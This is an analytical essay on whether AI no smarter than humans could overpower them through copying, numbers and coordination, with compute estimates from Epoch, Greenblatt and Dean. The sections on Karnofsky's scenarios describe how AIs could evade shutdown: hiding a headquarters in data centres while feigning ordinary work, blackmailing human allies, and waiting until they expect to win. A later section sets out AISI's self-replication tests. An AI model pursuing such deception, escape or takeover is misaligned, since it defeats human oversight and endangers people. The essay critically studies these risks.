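# Advantages of digital minds other than intelligence, and their role in the argument for AI catastrophe

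## The argument that AI no smarter than people could still overpower them

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. The term covers AI systems and also emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains (older texts call them uploads). It implies nothing about consciousness. Because a digital mind is software, its operator can copy it, pause it and restore it from a backup, which no one can do with a brain. It runs on electricity and can work through the night without food or sleep. The debate about AI risk now includes the separate question of whether these properties make AI dangerous, regardless of how intelligent it is.

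Most arguments that AI could bring about a catastrophe turn on superior intelligence: a machine far smarter than any person designs new weapons, manipulates people or out-plans them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a different argument in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that AIs have roughly human abilities and that there are a great many of them, several hundred million on his estimate. If they coordinated against humanity, he concludes, that alone would be a civilisation-level problem. "Capped-capability argument" is a convenient name for any argument of this form, which assumes AI no more capable, individual for individual, than the best humans. Written out, it has six premises:

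1. AI matches skilled humans at the work people do through a computer.
2. Its operators can run it in very large numbers, at or below the cost of human labour.
3. Each copy works longer than a person does, and loses less along the way.
4. What one copy learns, the others get.
5. The copies act together.
6. Such a population, if it opposed humans, could overpower them.

Premises 2 to 5 are the digital advantages. Premise 1 is stipulated for the sake of argument, because no existing system is at the human level across the board. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), says that current models are already superhuman in many respects but still not general enough to count as human-level. Its examples of recent feats by frontier systems include translating a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The report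 also allows that many cognitive tasks may continue to need humans. This unevenness matters when testing the argument against real events. When a group of AI agents does something alarming, the explanation may be their number, their teamwork, or that each of them is better than people at the skill in question. Only the first two explanations support the capped argument.

### How companies train and run a model

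The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, which are neural networks. A network's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network performs well. The longest and most expensive stage is pretraining, which uses a large, broad dataset. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower one. Running the trained model is called inference. The weights are fixed by then, as Poleg explains in *The 50 Words That Explain AI*, and the model produces its answer one token at a time. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.

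Engineers measure this computing work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs per second. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites the report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The premise about numbers depends on the company paying for training only once, however many copies it runs afterwards, and on the training hardware then being free to run them.

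An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own conversation or task. An agent is an instance that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a goal over many steps. All instances of a model have the same weights but different text in their context windows, which hold what an instance can take into account at one time. That text is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it.

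The premise "what one copy learns, the others get" can mean two things. It is trivially true of what the model learned in training, since every copy has that from the start. But what an instance learns while working is in its context window and doesn't change the weights. To pass it on, someone has to save it as text and give it to the other instances, train the model again, or combine the weights of copies that have trained separately. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has this last method in mind when he claims that digital minds can share knowledge far better than people can.

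### Sotala's classification and Bostrom's list

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) is the standard catalogue of what digital minds can do and people can't. Kaj Sotala sorted the advantages into four groups. Hardware advantages come from faster or larger computers. Self-improvement advantages come from a mind's ability to rewrite its own algorithms, add specialised mental modules, or alter its motivation so that it never gets bored. Co-operative advantages are copying, shared goals, better communication and the transfer of skills from one mind to another. The last group, human handicaps, covers the biases and self-serving beliefs that people have and a designed mind might lack.

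AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a similar list that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, drew up for his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The list has ten items, five on hardware and five on software. The hardware comparisons are better known. Neurons fire at a peak of about 200 times a second, seven orders of magnitude slower than a microprocessor. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second or less, while optical links carry signals at the speed of light. Human working memory holds four or five chunks of information. Among the software advantages, Bostrom describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal. He also describes a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour.

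This argument assumes that AI is no smarter than people, so it can't rely on many of these advantages. A mind that thinks faster, holds more in its head or reasons with fewer biases is a more capable individual, which the assumption rules out. The advantages from both lists are sorted below by whether they make an individual mind more capable.

| What the mind gains | Sotala | Bostrom | Place in the argument |
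|---|---|---|---|
| Faster thought | Serial processing power | Speed of elements; internal communication speed | Outside |
| A larger mind | Parallel power, memory | Number of elements; storage capacity | Outside |
| Redesign of its own thinking | Better algorithms; new mental modules | Editability; new modules, modalities and algorithms | Outside |
| Freedom from bias | Human handicaps | (none) | Outside |
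| No fatigue or boredom | Modifiable motivation | Reliability and lifespan | Premise 3 |
| Copies | Copyability | Duplicability | Premise 2 |
| Passing on what it learns | Transfer of skills | Memory sharing | Premise 4 |
| Common purpose | Perfect co-operation; superior communication | Goal coordination | Premise 5 |

Four of Bostrom's ten advantages are still relevant to this argument, and only one of those is about hardware. All the co-operative advantages in Sotala's paper are still relevant too, as is its item on motivation.

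Speed is hard to place in an argument that assumes AI is no smarter than people. Even a small speed advantage adds up. Sotala notes that a mind 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month each year. Bostrom calls a system that can do what a human mind can do, only much faster, a "speed superintelligence", according to Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry *Speed superintelligence*. By that definition, a much faster AI clearly violates the assumption. But if a job splits into independent pieces, one copy at ten times human speed gets through as much as ten copies at human speed, so it seems pedantic to exclude the single fast copy if the argument allows the ten.

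The difference shows when a job does not split. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering: if a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, then *n* processors finish it faster than one processor by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If copies of a mind take the place of processors, and 95% of a research project can be split into parallel pieces, a thousand copies will finish it a little under 20 times as fast as one copy would. No number of copies can do better than 20, because the remaining 5% has to happen in sequence. A faster mind would shorten that 5% too. Extra copies can also take on a larger problem in the same time, a point Sotala takes from the computer scientist John Gustafson. The capped argument can fairly count speed as extra volume of work, but not as a way to finish a plan that needs a year of consecutive steps in a week.

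Sotala notes that copying depends only on having enough hardware, but that perfect co-operation, better communication and the transfer of skills depend, to differing degrees, on minds being easy to understand and modify, as do most of the advantages in his other groups. Today's models only partly meet that condition. An engineer can change any weight in a network instantly, but it is hard to know which weights to change in order to add a skill or remove a motive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, says in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that training is more like growing something than building it. On Sotala's account, then, premise 2 is the most secure of the premises about digital advantages, and premises 4 and 5 need evidence of their own. Bostrom also says that direct memory transfer needs a standard format, which the first brain emulations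 would not have.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei's essay describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", the best-known picture of AI as a population. He imagines a model that can work on its own for days or weeks and can use every interface available to a person working remotely. The computers used to train it can run millions of instances, which can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people would. He then asks what a national security adviser should make of 50 million such beings appearing around 2027. He judges that the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

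Amodei assumes that each AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Both assumptions exceed the cap, so his conclusion about a takeover doesn't apply to AIs that are merely as good as people. His points about millions of instances, long unsupervised tasks and collaboration still apply. But he claims only that the copies would collaborate the way humans do, which is a much weaker claim than Sotala's perfect co-operation.

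Some of the disagreement over whether the danger "needs superintelligence" is about what the word means. Genewein and colleagues describe artificial superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They add that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. A large enough group of human-level AIs could therefore qualify, provided it outperformed the experts. The capped argument limits only how intelligent each individual AI is, so it allows for a group this powerful.

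### From having advantages to overpowering people

Having advantages over people would not by itself enable digital minds to overpower them, as the philosopher John Danaher pointed out in a commentary on Sotala for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He lays out a doomsday argument with three premises: doom is likely if an entity vastly more powerful than humans has goals contrary to theirs, any AI above the human level would probably be that powerful, and it would probably have such goals. Sotala's catalogue of advantages helps only with the second premise, and Danaher finds even that connection sketchy. Someone would have to show that the advantages are decisive and of the right kind, since a workforce of millions that never tires might transform accountancy and still be unable to defeat an army.

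Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as Earth's and growing fast, that sets out to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people would be right to worry about this, and so should worry about an equally large population of disembodied AIs. The AIs could make money by trading, recruit or blackmail human allies, operate robots remotely and do weapons research.

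Karnofsky grants that people's ability to switch off servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find somewhere safe from shutdown. Human allies could rent servers in their own names, or the AIs could exploit security holes to use a company's data centre as their headquarters while appearing to do ordinary work. He also responds to the objection that AIs controlled by many different people would balance one another. If the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, he argues, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans.

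Karnofsky's scenarios are speculative, as he says, and they depend heavily on premise 5. The hidden headquarters scenario works only if a great many instances keep to one plan for a long time, on machines whose owners can inspect them, and none of them gives the plan away. If their coordination is unreliable, or if people can detect it, switching the AIs off is a much better answer than he allows.

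There is a plausible theoretical reason to expect copies to coordinate well. The economist Mancur Olson showed that large groups of self-interested people struggle to secure even goods they all want, because each member's contribution is negligible and each does better by leaving the effort to others. Sotala argues that minds built without self-interest would escape this problem, especially if they were copies and deleting any one of them hardly affected their common aim. Danaher doubts that it is so simple, because some capacity for self-interest might be useful to any advanced machine. Sotala also notes that emulated people might cooperate no better than people do now. If premise 2 held without premise 5 in this way, the copies would compete with one another, which could drive their wages down to the cost of the hardware and make their numbers a handicap.

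An argument for catastrophe can also do without premise 5. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. As machines replace people in one role after another, that need disappears, and people lose their influence even if the machines never conspire. This argument still depends on AI labour being cheap and plentiful, but it relies on competition rather than the conspiracy in Karnofsky's argument. Evidence that AI agents coordinate badly would therefore weaken his argument but not this one.

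Premise 6 is also conditional, and none of the six premises gives a reason why AIs would oppose humans. Karnofsky explicitly leaves that question for elsewhere. Amodei, who addresses it, rejects the view that misalignment (AI acting on goals its makers did not intend) is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but he considers it a real risk because models behave in ways nobody predicted. The capped argument is about what would happen in a conflict, so someone who accepts all six premises can still think a conflict is unlikely.

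### What to ask of each advantage

How much each of these advantages contributes depends on whether it exists in current systems or only in hypothetical ones, how large it is, what it costs, and whether it belongs to the AI or to whoever runs the AI.

The size of an AI population is hard to judge because an instance is a poor unit of measurement. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, describes a company that rolls out a new model as having a small civilisation's worth of AI minds at once. Although Yudkowsky and Soares are among the most pessimistic writers on AI, they put little weight on this comparison because they doubt that one instance will ever be much like one person. They fear AI far more capable than humans. A count of instances therefore has to be converted into human work before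 it can be used to assess premise 2, and the conversion will differ from task to task.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year, a figure they consider conservative. If the cost fell fourfold each year, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They warn, however, that more advanced AI may need much more computing power, and that competition may force everyone to use the more advanced systems. In that case, the cheap copies would be of older models.

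The question of ownership gets the least attention, and copying is an example of why it matters. At present, it is mostly companies that copy AI, and a developer can start a thousand instances with a command. An instance normally cannot start any copies outside the systems its operator gave it. It may be able to launch helpers inside those systems if the operator has allowed this, but the operator pays for the hardware and can stop all of them.

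Karnofsky's two scenarios differ in who copies the AI. In the one he thinks more likely, people make many copies because it is profitable, and the AIs need only find each other and a safe base. In the other, people keep AI scarce, and a single AI has to break into servers and copy itself. In 2012, Sotala estimated roughly how many copies an AI could make this way. He started with his largest estimate for a botnet (a network of computers under a criminal's control), which was 350,000 machines. Assuming that each machine had a hundred times the power of a personal computer of the day and that a mind needs 10^13 FLOP/s to run, he got 12,000 copies. That many would be a serious nuisance, but Karnofsky's figure for copies made by the developer is more than ten thousand times larger.

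An advantage that first belongs to an AI's operator may later pass to the AI itself. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes companies staffed entirely by AI, which would have collective advantages unrelated to raw IQ. For example, a firm could copy its best engineer a million times or replace every middle manager with a copy of its chief executive. Patel is only 25% sure that this picture is roughly right. In it, the firm holds all the advantages, and the AI workers have no aims apart from the firm's profit. But he concedes in a footnote that it would be a serious problem if the AIs running the company suddenly knew everything that goes on in it while the shareholders knew as little as they do now.

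## Karnofsky's count of AI copies and the counts made since

Karnofsky's several hundred million AIs come from a single division in a footnote to the Cold Takes essay. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. If the developer then spends as much computing on running the model as it spent on training it, it gets

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds

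of running time. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to a little over 300 million years of work by one copy, or one year of work by 300 million copies.

The result is an amount of work, measured in worker-years, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training run lasted. If training took a year, the same hardware can run about 300 million copies at once. If it took 100 days, the hardware must be more than three times as powerful and can run over a billion. The copies also work every hour of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion employees.

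Karnofsky points out that even without that adjustment, the population would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He regards this as a starting point, because the AIs could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. He thinks the population could quickly reach the billions this way.

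### How much depends on the size of the training run

Both inputs come from the "biological anchors" report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who estimated how much computing human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky's figure for running the AI is a tenth of her central estimate. His figure for training it is about ten times her central estimate of the computing power available for a training run in 2036. Both choices raise the count. With 10^29 FLOP for training and 10^15 FLOP/s for running, the same division gives only about 3 million worker-years. But Karnofsky was describing a world where human-level AI arrives around 2036, which is early by the report's standards. He notes that Cotra's central assumptions would give a larger population than his, since AI would arrive later.

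Real training runs are far smaller than 10^30 FLOP. As of September 2025, the largest with a published estimate took about 5 × 10^26. Dividing that by Karnofsky's figure for the computing needed to run one copy for a year gives about 160,000 worker-years, roughly a year's work by the workforce of a medium-sized city. This count is 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's only because the training run is 2,000 times smaller.

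By this rule, the more computing it takes to train human-level AI, the more copies its developer can run on the first day, so a training method that needs little computing would lead to a small first population. People who expect human-level AI very soon should therefore expect fewer copies at first than Karnofsky did, unless they think the developer will have much more hardware than it used for training.

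That last condition is quite plausible, because a company whose AI could do any remote job would earn more from a rented chip than almost any other customer could, and so could outbid them for the world's cloud computing. Karnofsky's rule is best read as an estimate of how many copies a developer could run before it sought more hardware.

### Epoch's count of digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, tried to estimate how much labour existing AI systems could supply. It measured this labour in digital workers, where one digital worker is the AI output that matches one human's working day on tasks AI can already do. To get the number of digital workers, it estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day and divided that by the number of tokens needed to replace one person's working day.

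Epoch estimated the daily tokens in two ways, using OpenAI's GPT-5 as its example. The first starts from hardware. Based on press reports, Epoch estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, for running models. It assumed that chips running a language model achieve 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which gives about 10^25 FLOP a day. Producing one token takes about two operations for each weight the model uses. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion weights at a time, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and the total is between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

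The second estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT handled around 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for companies that use the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two estimates and got a median of about 19 trillion. Google reported that its own models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day, which suggests that Epoch's estimate is the right order of magnitude.

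The number of tokens in a human working day is harder to estimate. Epoch first used the speed of human thought, which it put at 380 words a minute. That comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, and dividing 19 trillion by this figure gives 80 million workers. But this method assumes that a token of GPT-5's output is worth the same as a token of human thought, which isn't true for many tasks. GPT-5 may write pages of working to reach a conclusion that a programmer reaches in a moment. On other tasks, such as translation, it uses far fewer tokens than a person.

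Epoch also looked at tasks that the evaluation organisation METR had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the same 19 trillion tokens would supply only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two conversions and got a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

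An older method of counting divides the available computing power by an estimate of the brain's. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day would run only about 100,000 workers around the clock. This method would suit a copied human brain better than a language model, which can do some human tasks with much less computation than a brain and can't do others at all. Estimates of the brain's computing power are also very uncertain.

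On these figures, Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run an AI looks better than his estimate for training one. If 10^25 FLOP a day supports 7 million digital workers, each needs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per working day, which works out to 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s over eight hours, about half what he assumed. Epoch's interval is wide, so the agreement is partly luck, but existing chips do seem able to run AI labour with about as little compute as he supposed. The AI they run is much less capable than his human-level AI.

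Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, which has 2.1 million people. But Epoch acknowledges that OpenAI couldn't do the jobs of 7 million people, because almost every job includes tasks that current AI can't do at any price. Epoch's count is evidence about premise 2 of the capped-capability argument, while premise 1 is still false.

### What the chips of 2026 could run

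The hardware figure is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, split roughly evenly between running models and research, which includes training. About 870,000 were therefore running models, nearly twice the number used in the count of 7 million. The table extends the calculation to the five developers that Epoch covers, on the assumptions that each uses half of its chips to run models, which Epoch reports only for OpenAI, and that each chip supports about 15 digital workers, as in the 2025 count.

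| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 (median) | Epoch's 90% interval | Digital workers (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 13 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 7 million |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4 million |

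The total is about 45 million. This estimate has all the uncertainty of the original count, so the true number could be 20 times lower or 40 times higher. Newer models may also use more tokens per task, and agents on long jobs have long context windows, which chips process less efficiently.

These five developers used less than half of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. If all of them had run models like GPT-5, they would have supported around 230 million digital workers, by this report's calculation. This is close to the population that Karnofsky expected one developer to control in about 2036. In practice, much of that hardware is used to recommend videos, select advertisements or do other work unrelated to language models.

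OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies together held a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they couldn't grow faster than the chip industry. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, and the leading companies would need the industry to more than double that spending every year to keep quadrupling their computing power. The growth to billions of AI copies that Karnofsky describes might therefore have to wait until more chip factories are built, unless AI itself made the economy grow much faster or found ways to run on far less hardware.

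The number of AIs actually working together is much smaller than any of these potential numbers. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents running at a time on its most-used internal platform, while its chips could support 9 million digital workers by the calculation above. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first excludes everything Anthropic runs for customers and an agent can do more or less than one person's work. An agent that wrote 50 tokens a second all day would produce 4.3 million tokens, which at Epoch's rates for METR's tasks is the work of between half a person and five people.

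Most of the 19 trillion tokens in Epoch's count are answers to unconnected questions from ChatGPT users. The instance that writes an answer has no knowledge of the other conversations and usually no task left to pursue when it has finished. The figure of seven million digital workers is therefore a sensible measure of how much labour OpenAI can sell, but a poor measure of how many AIs could join a plot. For the argument about catastrophe, the relevant number is how many agents work for long periods and can communicate. Thirty thousand of those inside one company is already a large group, though a tiny one next to Karnofsky's.

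### Fewer and more expensive copies at first

The counts so far assume that a human-level worker will be cheap to run as soon as it exists. Developers have since found that a model often does better if it produces many more tokens before answering, so the first AI to match top experts might be very expensive to run. In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt supposes that the first such AI costs ten times as much as a human expert on $300 an hour, and that its developer can spend $15 million an hour on computing. That would pay for 5,000 AIs at a time. Each would work about four hours for every hour a person works, so the developer would have the equivalent of 20,000 experts.

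He reached $15 million by taking OpenAI's spending of about $5 billion a year and tripling it three times. That part of the forecast is holding up, since OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times its 2025 budget. The tenfold cost is only an assumption, but if it is correct, the first population of expert-level AIs would be about the size of a large university's staff and could hardly threaten anyone through numbers alone.

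Greenblatt doesn't expect the shortage to last. He estimates that the cost of a given level of performance had recently fallen about twentyfold in a year. If it fell fiftyfold, 20,000 would become a million in one year, and in a discussion under the post he said three months or less was plausible. He also raises a difficulty for the capped argument. By the time a developer can afford millions of expert-level AIs, it can probably also afford a smaller number that are much better than any expert, so a huge population of AIs that are all merely as good as people may never exist.

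*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, goes further in this direction. It projects that by the end of 2027 the leading company will run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, and together thinking as much as 50 million people. Dean expects these AIs to be superintelligent, so they fall outside the cap, but his breakdown of how the company uses its chips is still useful. Running the copies takes only 6% of the chips, while about 35% go to experiments the copies design and another 20% to producing training data. AI researchers need computing for their experiments as well as for their thinking, so a company that used all its chips to run copies, as Karnofsky's calculation supposes, would have millions of researchers and no chips left for their experiments.

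Dean's hardware projections have been close so far. He expected a world stock of 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. His claims about what the chips will run are much more speculative, and he says they depend on the scenario's rapid progress.

### If capability stalled at the human level

The number of copies would matter most if AI reached the human level and then stayed there for some years. One name for this scenario is an "AI coldsnap", after past AI winters, when progress stalled and funding fell sharply. It could happen if current training methods stopped working at around that level, or if the next training run took a long time to prepare. Governments might also be alarmed enough by human-level AI to forbid anything stronger, developers might keep promises to stop, or a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply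 of advanced chips.

In a coldsnap, nobody can make up for a small population by making each AI smarter. With 20,000 expert-level AIs, a few laboratories and trading firms would do very well, but most people would notice little. A hundred million, close to the number of full-time workers in the United States, could change most office work within a few years. The number also depends on what caused the stall. A ban on training would free the chips that developers now use for research, which would let OpenAI run roughly twice as many AIs. A war over Taiwan would stop the stock of hardware from growing, so the population could increase only as fast as people, or the AIs themselves, made the software more efficient.

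The capped argument fits this scenario best. Without a stall, human-level AI might be a brief stage before something more capable, and the usual arguments about superintelligence would apply instead. Someone who thinks a coldsnap is unlikely can still find Karnofsky's argument useful, because it shows that the danger could begin before superintelligence arrives, but they have less reason to care whether the count is 3 million or 300 million.

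### Whether a large population could overpower people

For premise 6, that such a population could overpower people, Karnofsky relies mainly on his comparison with a hostile planet that acts only through the internet. The comparison shows that AIs could be dangerous without bodies. But the people on that planet have their own land, factories and power stations, whereas the AIs run on hardware that belongs to their opponents. Even the companies that train AIs mostly don't own the hardware they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

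This is why Karnofsky's AIs need a headquarters that is safe from people trying to switch them off. He says in the Cold Takes essay that a relatively modest amount of property could house a huge population. Epoch's numbers partly support this. A thousand H100 equivalents would support about 15,000 digital workers and draw roughly a megawatt (arithmetic), which a rented building could supply without attracting attention. To house 100 million, the AIs would need about 7 million H100 equivalents and over 7 gigawatts, which is around four times the capacity of all the data centres OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 and too much to hide.

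So a population of AIs could stay hidden only if it were small. More efficient chips and software will loosen this limit but not remove it, because the humans' own AIs will benefit from them too. The AIs' better option is Karnofsky's other one, pretending to work for the company that runs them, because then they have to hide only their purpose.

The world might also be unable to put so many new workers to use quickly. Karnofsky expects the AIs to gain wealth and influence mostly by being profitable, but a company that acquired a million capable employees overnight wouldn't know what to do with them. Someone would have to divide up the work, check it and stop the employees from duplicating one another's work. I think this objection is weaker than it first appears. Users can divide up the work themselves. ChatGPT went from 451 million messages a day to 2.6 billion in the year to June 2025,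 according to Epoch AI, and no manager had to find a use for each one. Human-level AIs could also manage one another, and by the time they exist, firms will have had years of practice with weaker ones. The objection applies mainly to large joint projects, such as designing a new drug, and makes a sudden transformation less likely than one over several years.

Physical work is a more serious constraint. A new kind of weapon needs materials, precise manufacturing and repeated tests, and a pathogen grows no faster in a laboratory when more AIs are studying it. Amdahl's law applies here too, because laboratory time cannot be split among the AIs. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, and adding planners shortens the construction time only a little. Science also may not speed up in proportion to the number of scientists. The world has many times more scientists than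 it had in 1950, but few people think that discoveries arrive correspondingly faster.

Much of this is compatible with Karnofsky's scenario. He lists several ways AIs could gain power, some of which need little new technology. AIs might already be operating drones and other military equipment for governments, or they might break into so many computer systems that they could disable everyone else's. In his main scenario, the AIs mostly behave well for years while people build them more robots and give them more responsibility, and they act only when they expect to win. Because physical work is slow, AIs couldn't win quickly with newly invented weapons. They could still build up power slowly, but that would give people more time to notice.

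Karnofsky guesses that there will be warning signs, perhaps individual AIs caught stealing or exploiting security holes, but doubts that these would be enough to prevent a takeover. He compares the situation to civil wars, in which people go from not fighting to fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance of success. The analogy is fair if the AIs can communicate in secret, as ordinary rebels can, but a company can usually read its agents' messages.

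### Rival states and the balance of power

Other states would have their own reasons to react long before any rebellion. If one American company suddenly had the equivalent of 300 million skilled workers, the Chinese government would probably see that as a threat to its survival, and the American government would probably react the same way to a Chinese company. Whichever country was behind would try to catch up, steal the model or sabotage the other's data centres. The leading developer might then keep its lead for only a year or so, and much of its AI workforce would be working on defence.

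It's unclear whether this rivalry makes an AI takeover harder or easier. It could make takeover harder because any one population of AIs would have competitors. But frightened governments would also put AIs in charge of weapons sooner, spend less time checking whether they were safe, and build data centres to survive an attack. A data centre like that, with its own power supply and a staff sworn to secrecy, would make a good headquarters for the AIs Karnofsky describes.

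Karnofsky answered the balance-of-power objection by saying that only the totals matter if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate. That condition is demanding. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. If every copy of OpenAI's models turned against humanity and no other models did, people would still control six to nine times as much AI hardware as those copies did. For all AIs to be on one side, models from several competing companies would have to cooperate, along with models that anyone can download and run, which have thousands of owners.

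Coordination of that kind goes well beyond cooperation among copies of one model. It could be easier if the two leading companies came to use 80% of the world's AI computing, as in Epoch's illustration, because a conspiracy would then need to include only two families of models. It could also be easier if companies trained their models by similar methods, which might give the models similar faults. I think premise 6 is quite plausible for a population that includes most of the world's AIs, but implausible for the copies of a single model while its maker has strong competitors.

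### Copies that an AI makes for itself

In all these counts, people make the copies. Karnofsky also describes a scenario in which people keep AI scarce and a single AI has to copy itself. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", in which the tinder is computing hardware that an escaped AI could rent or break into. At present that hardware is in use. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026 as Anthropic and OpenAI bought up capacity, so an escaped AI would have to outbid them or steal what it needed.

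AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves onto other computers. Its tests, called RepliBench, cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy there, and keeping it running. The tasks include passing banks' identity checks and buying time from a cloud provider. AISI runs them in a sealed environment and simulates outside services where possible. On 11 of the 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time.

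AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require an AI to complete many of them in sequence without being noticed. If each of five steps worked 60% of the time and any failure ended the attempt, the whole chain would succeed about 8% of the time (0.6^5), even without the added difficulty of real conditions. The models were also weakest at the later stages, installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI says that a model that fails the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still be unable to.

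These results are over a year old, and AISI has announced no newer ones for self-replication in the posts it has listed up to late October 2026. Models have improved at related skills since then. In its 2025 report, AISI found that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyberattacks. In 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-stage attacks. Breaking into a series of machines and keeping access to them is similar to the parts of self-replication where the 2025 models did worst, so the old scores probably understate what current models can do.

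## Hanson's economy of copied human minds

Hardware limits how many AI workers could exist, but how many would be worth running depends on what they can earn. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has studied that question since the 1990s. The workers in his models are emulations, copies of human minds that he first called uploads and later ems. An em thinks about as well as the person it copies, so Hanson's models make the same assumption about ability as the capped-capability argument.

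### When another copy pays for itself

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposes that engineers learn to simulate a brain cell by cell before anyone knows how to design an intelligent machine from scratch. He imagines a contract lawyer who has become an upload, or simulation of this kind. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would get none of her possessions and would have to find its own job. Hanson argues that she might still agree if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its hardware, as long as its wages would also cover the repayments.

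Many uploads would refuse such an offer, but even a few willing ones would keep copying themselves until the wage for contract lawyers fell to the lowest that any of them would accept.

Suppose a country has 1,000 contract lawyers earning $100,000 a year each, and the wage halves each time the number of lawyers quadruples. Running an upload costs $10,000 a year, including repayments on its hardware.

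| Lawyers | Yearly wage | Left after running costs | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $100 million |
| 4,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $200 million |
| 25,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $500 million |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $1 billion |

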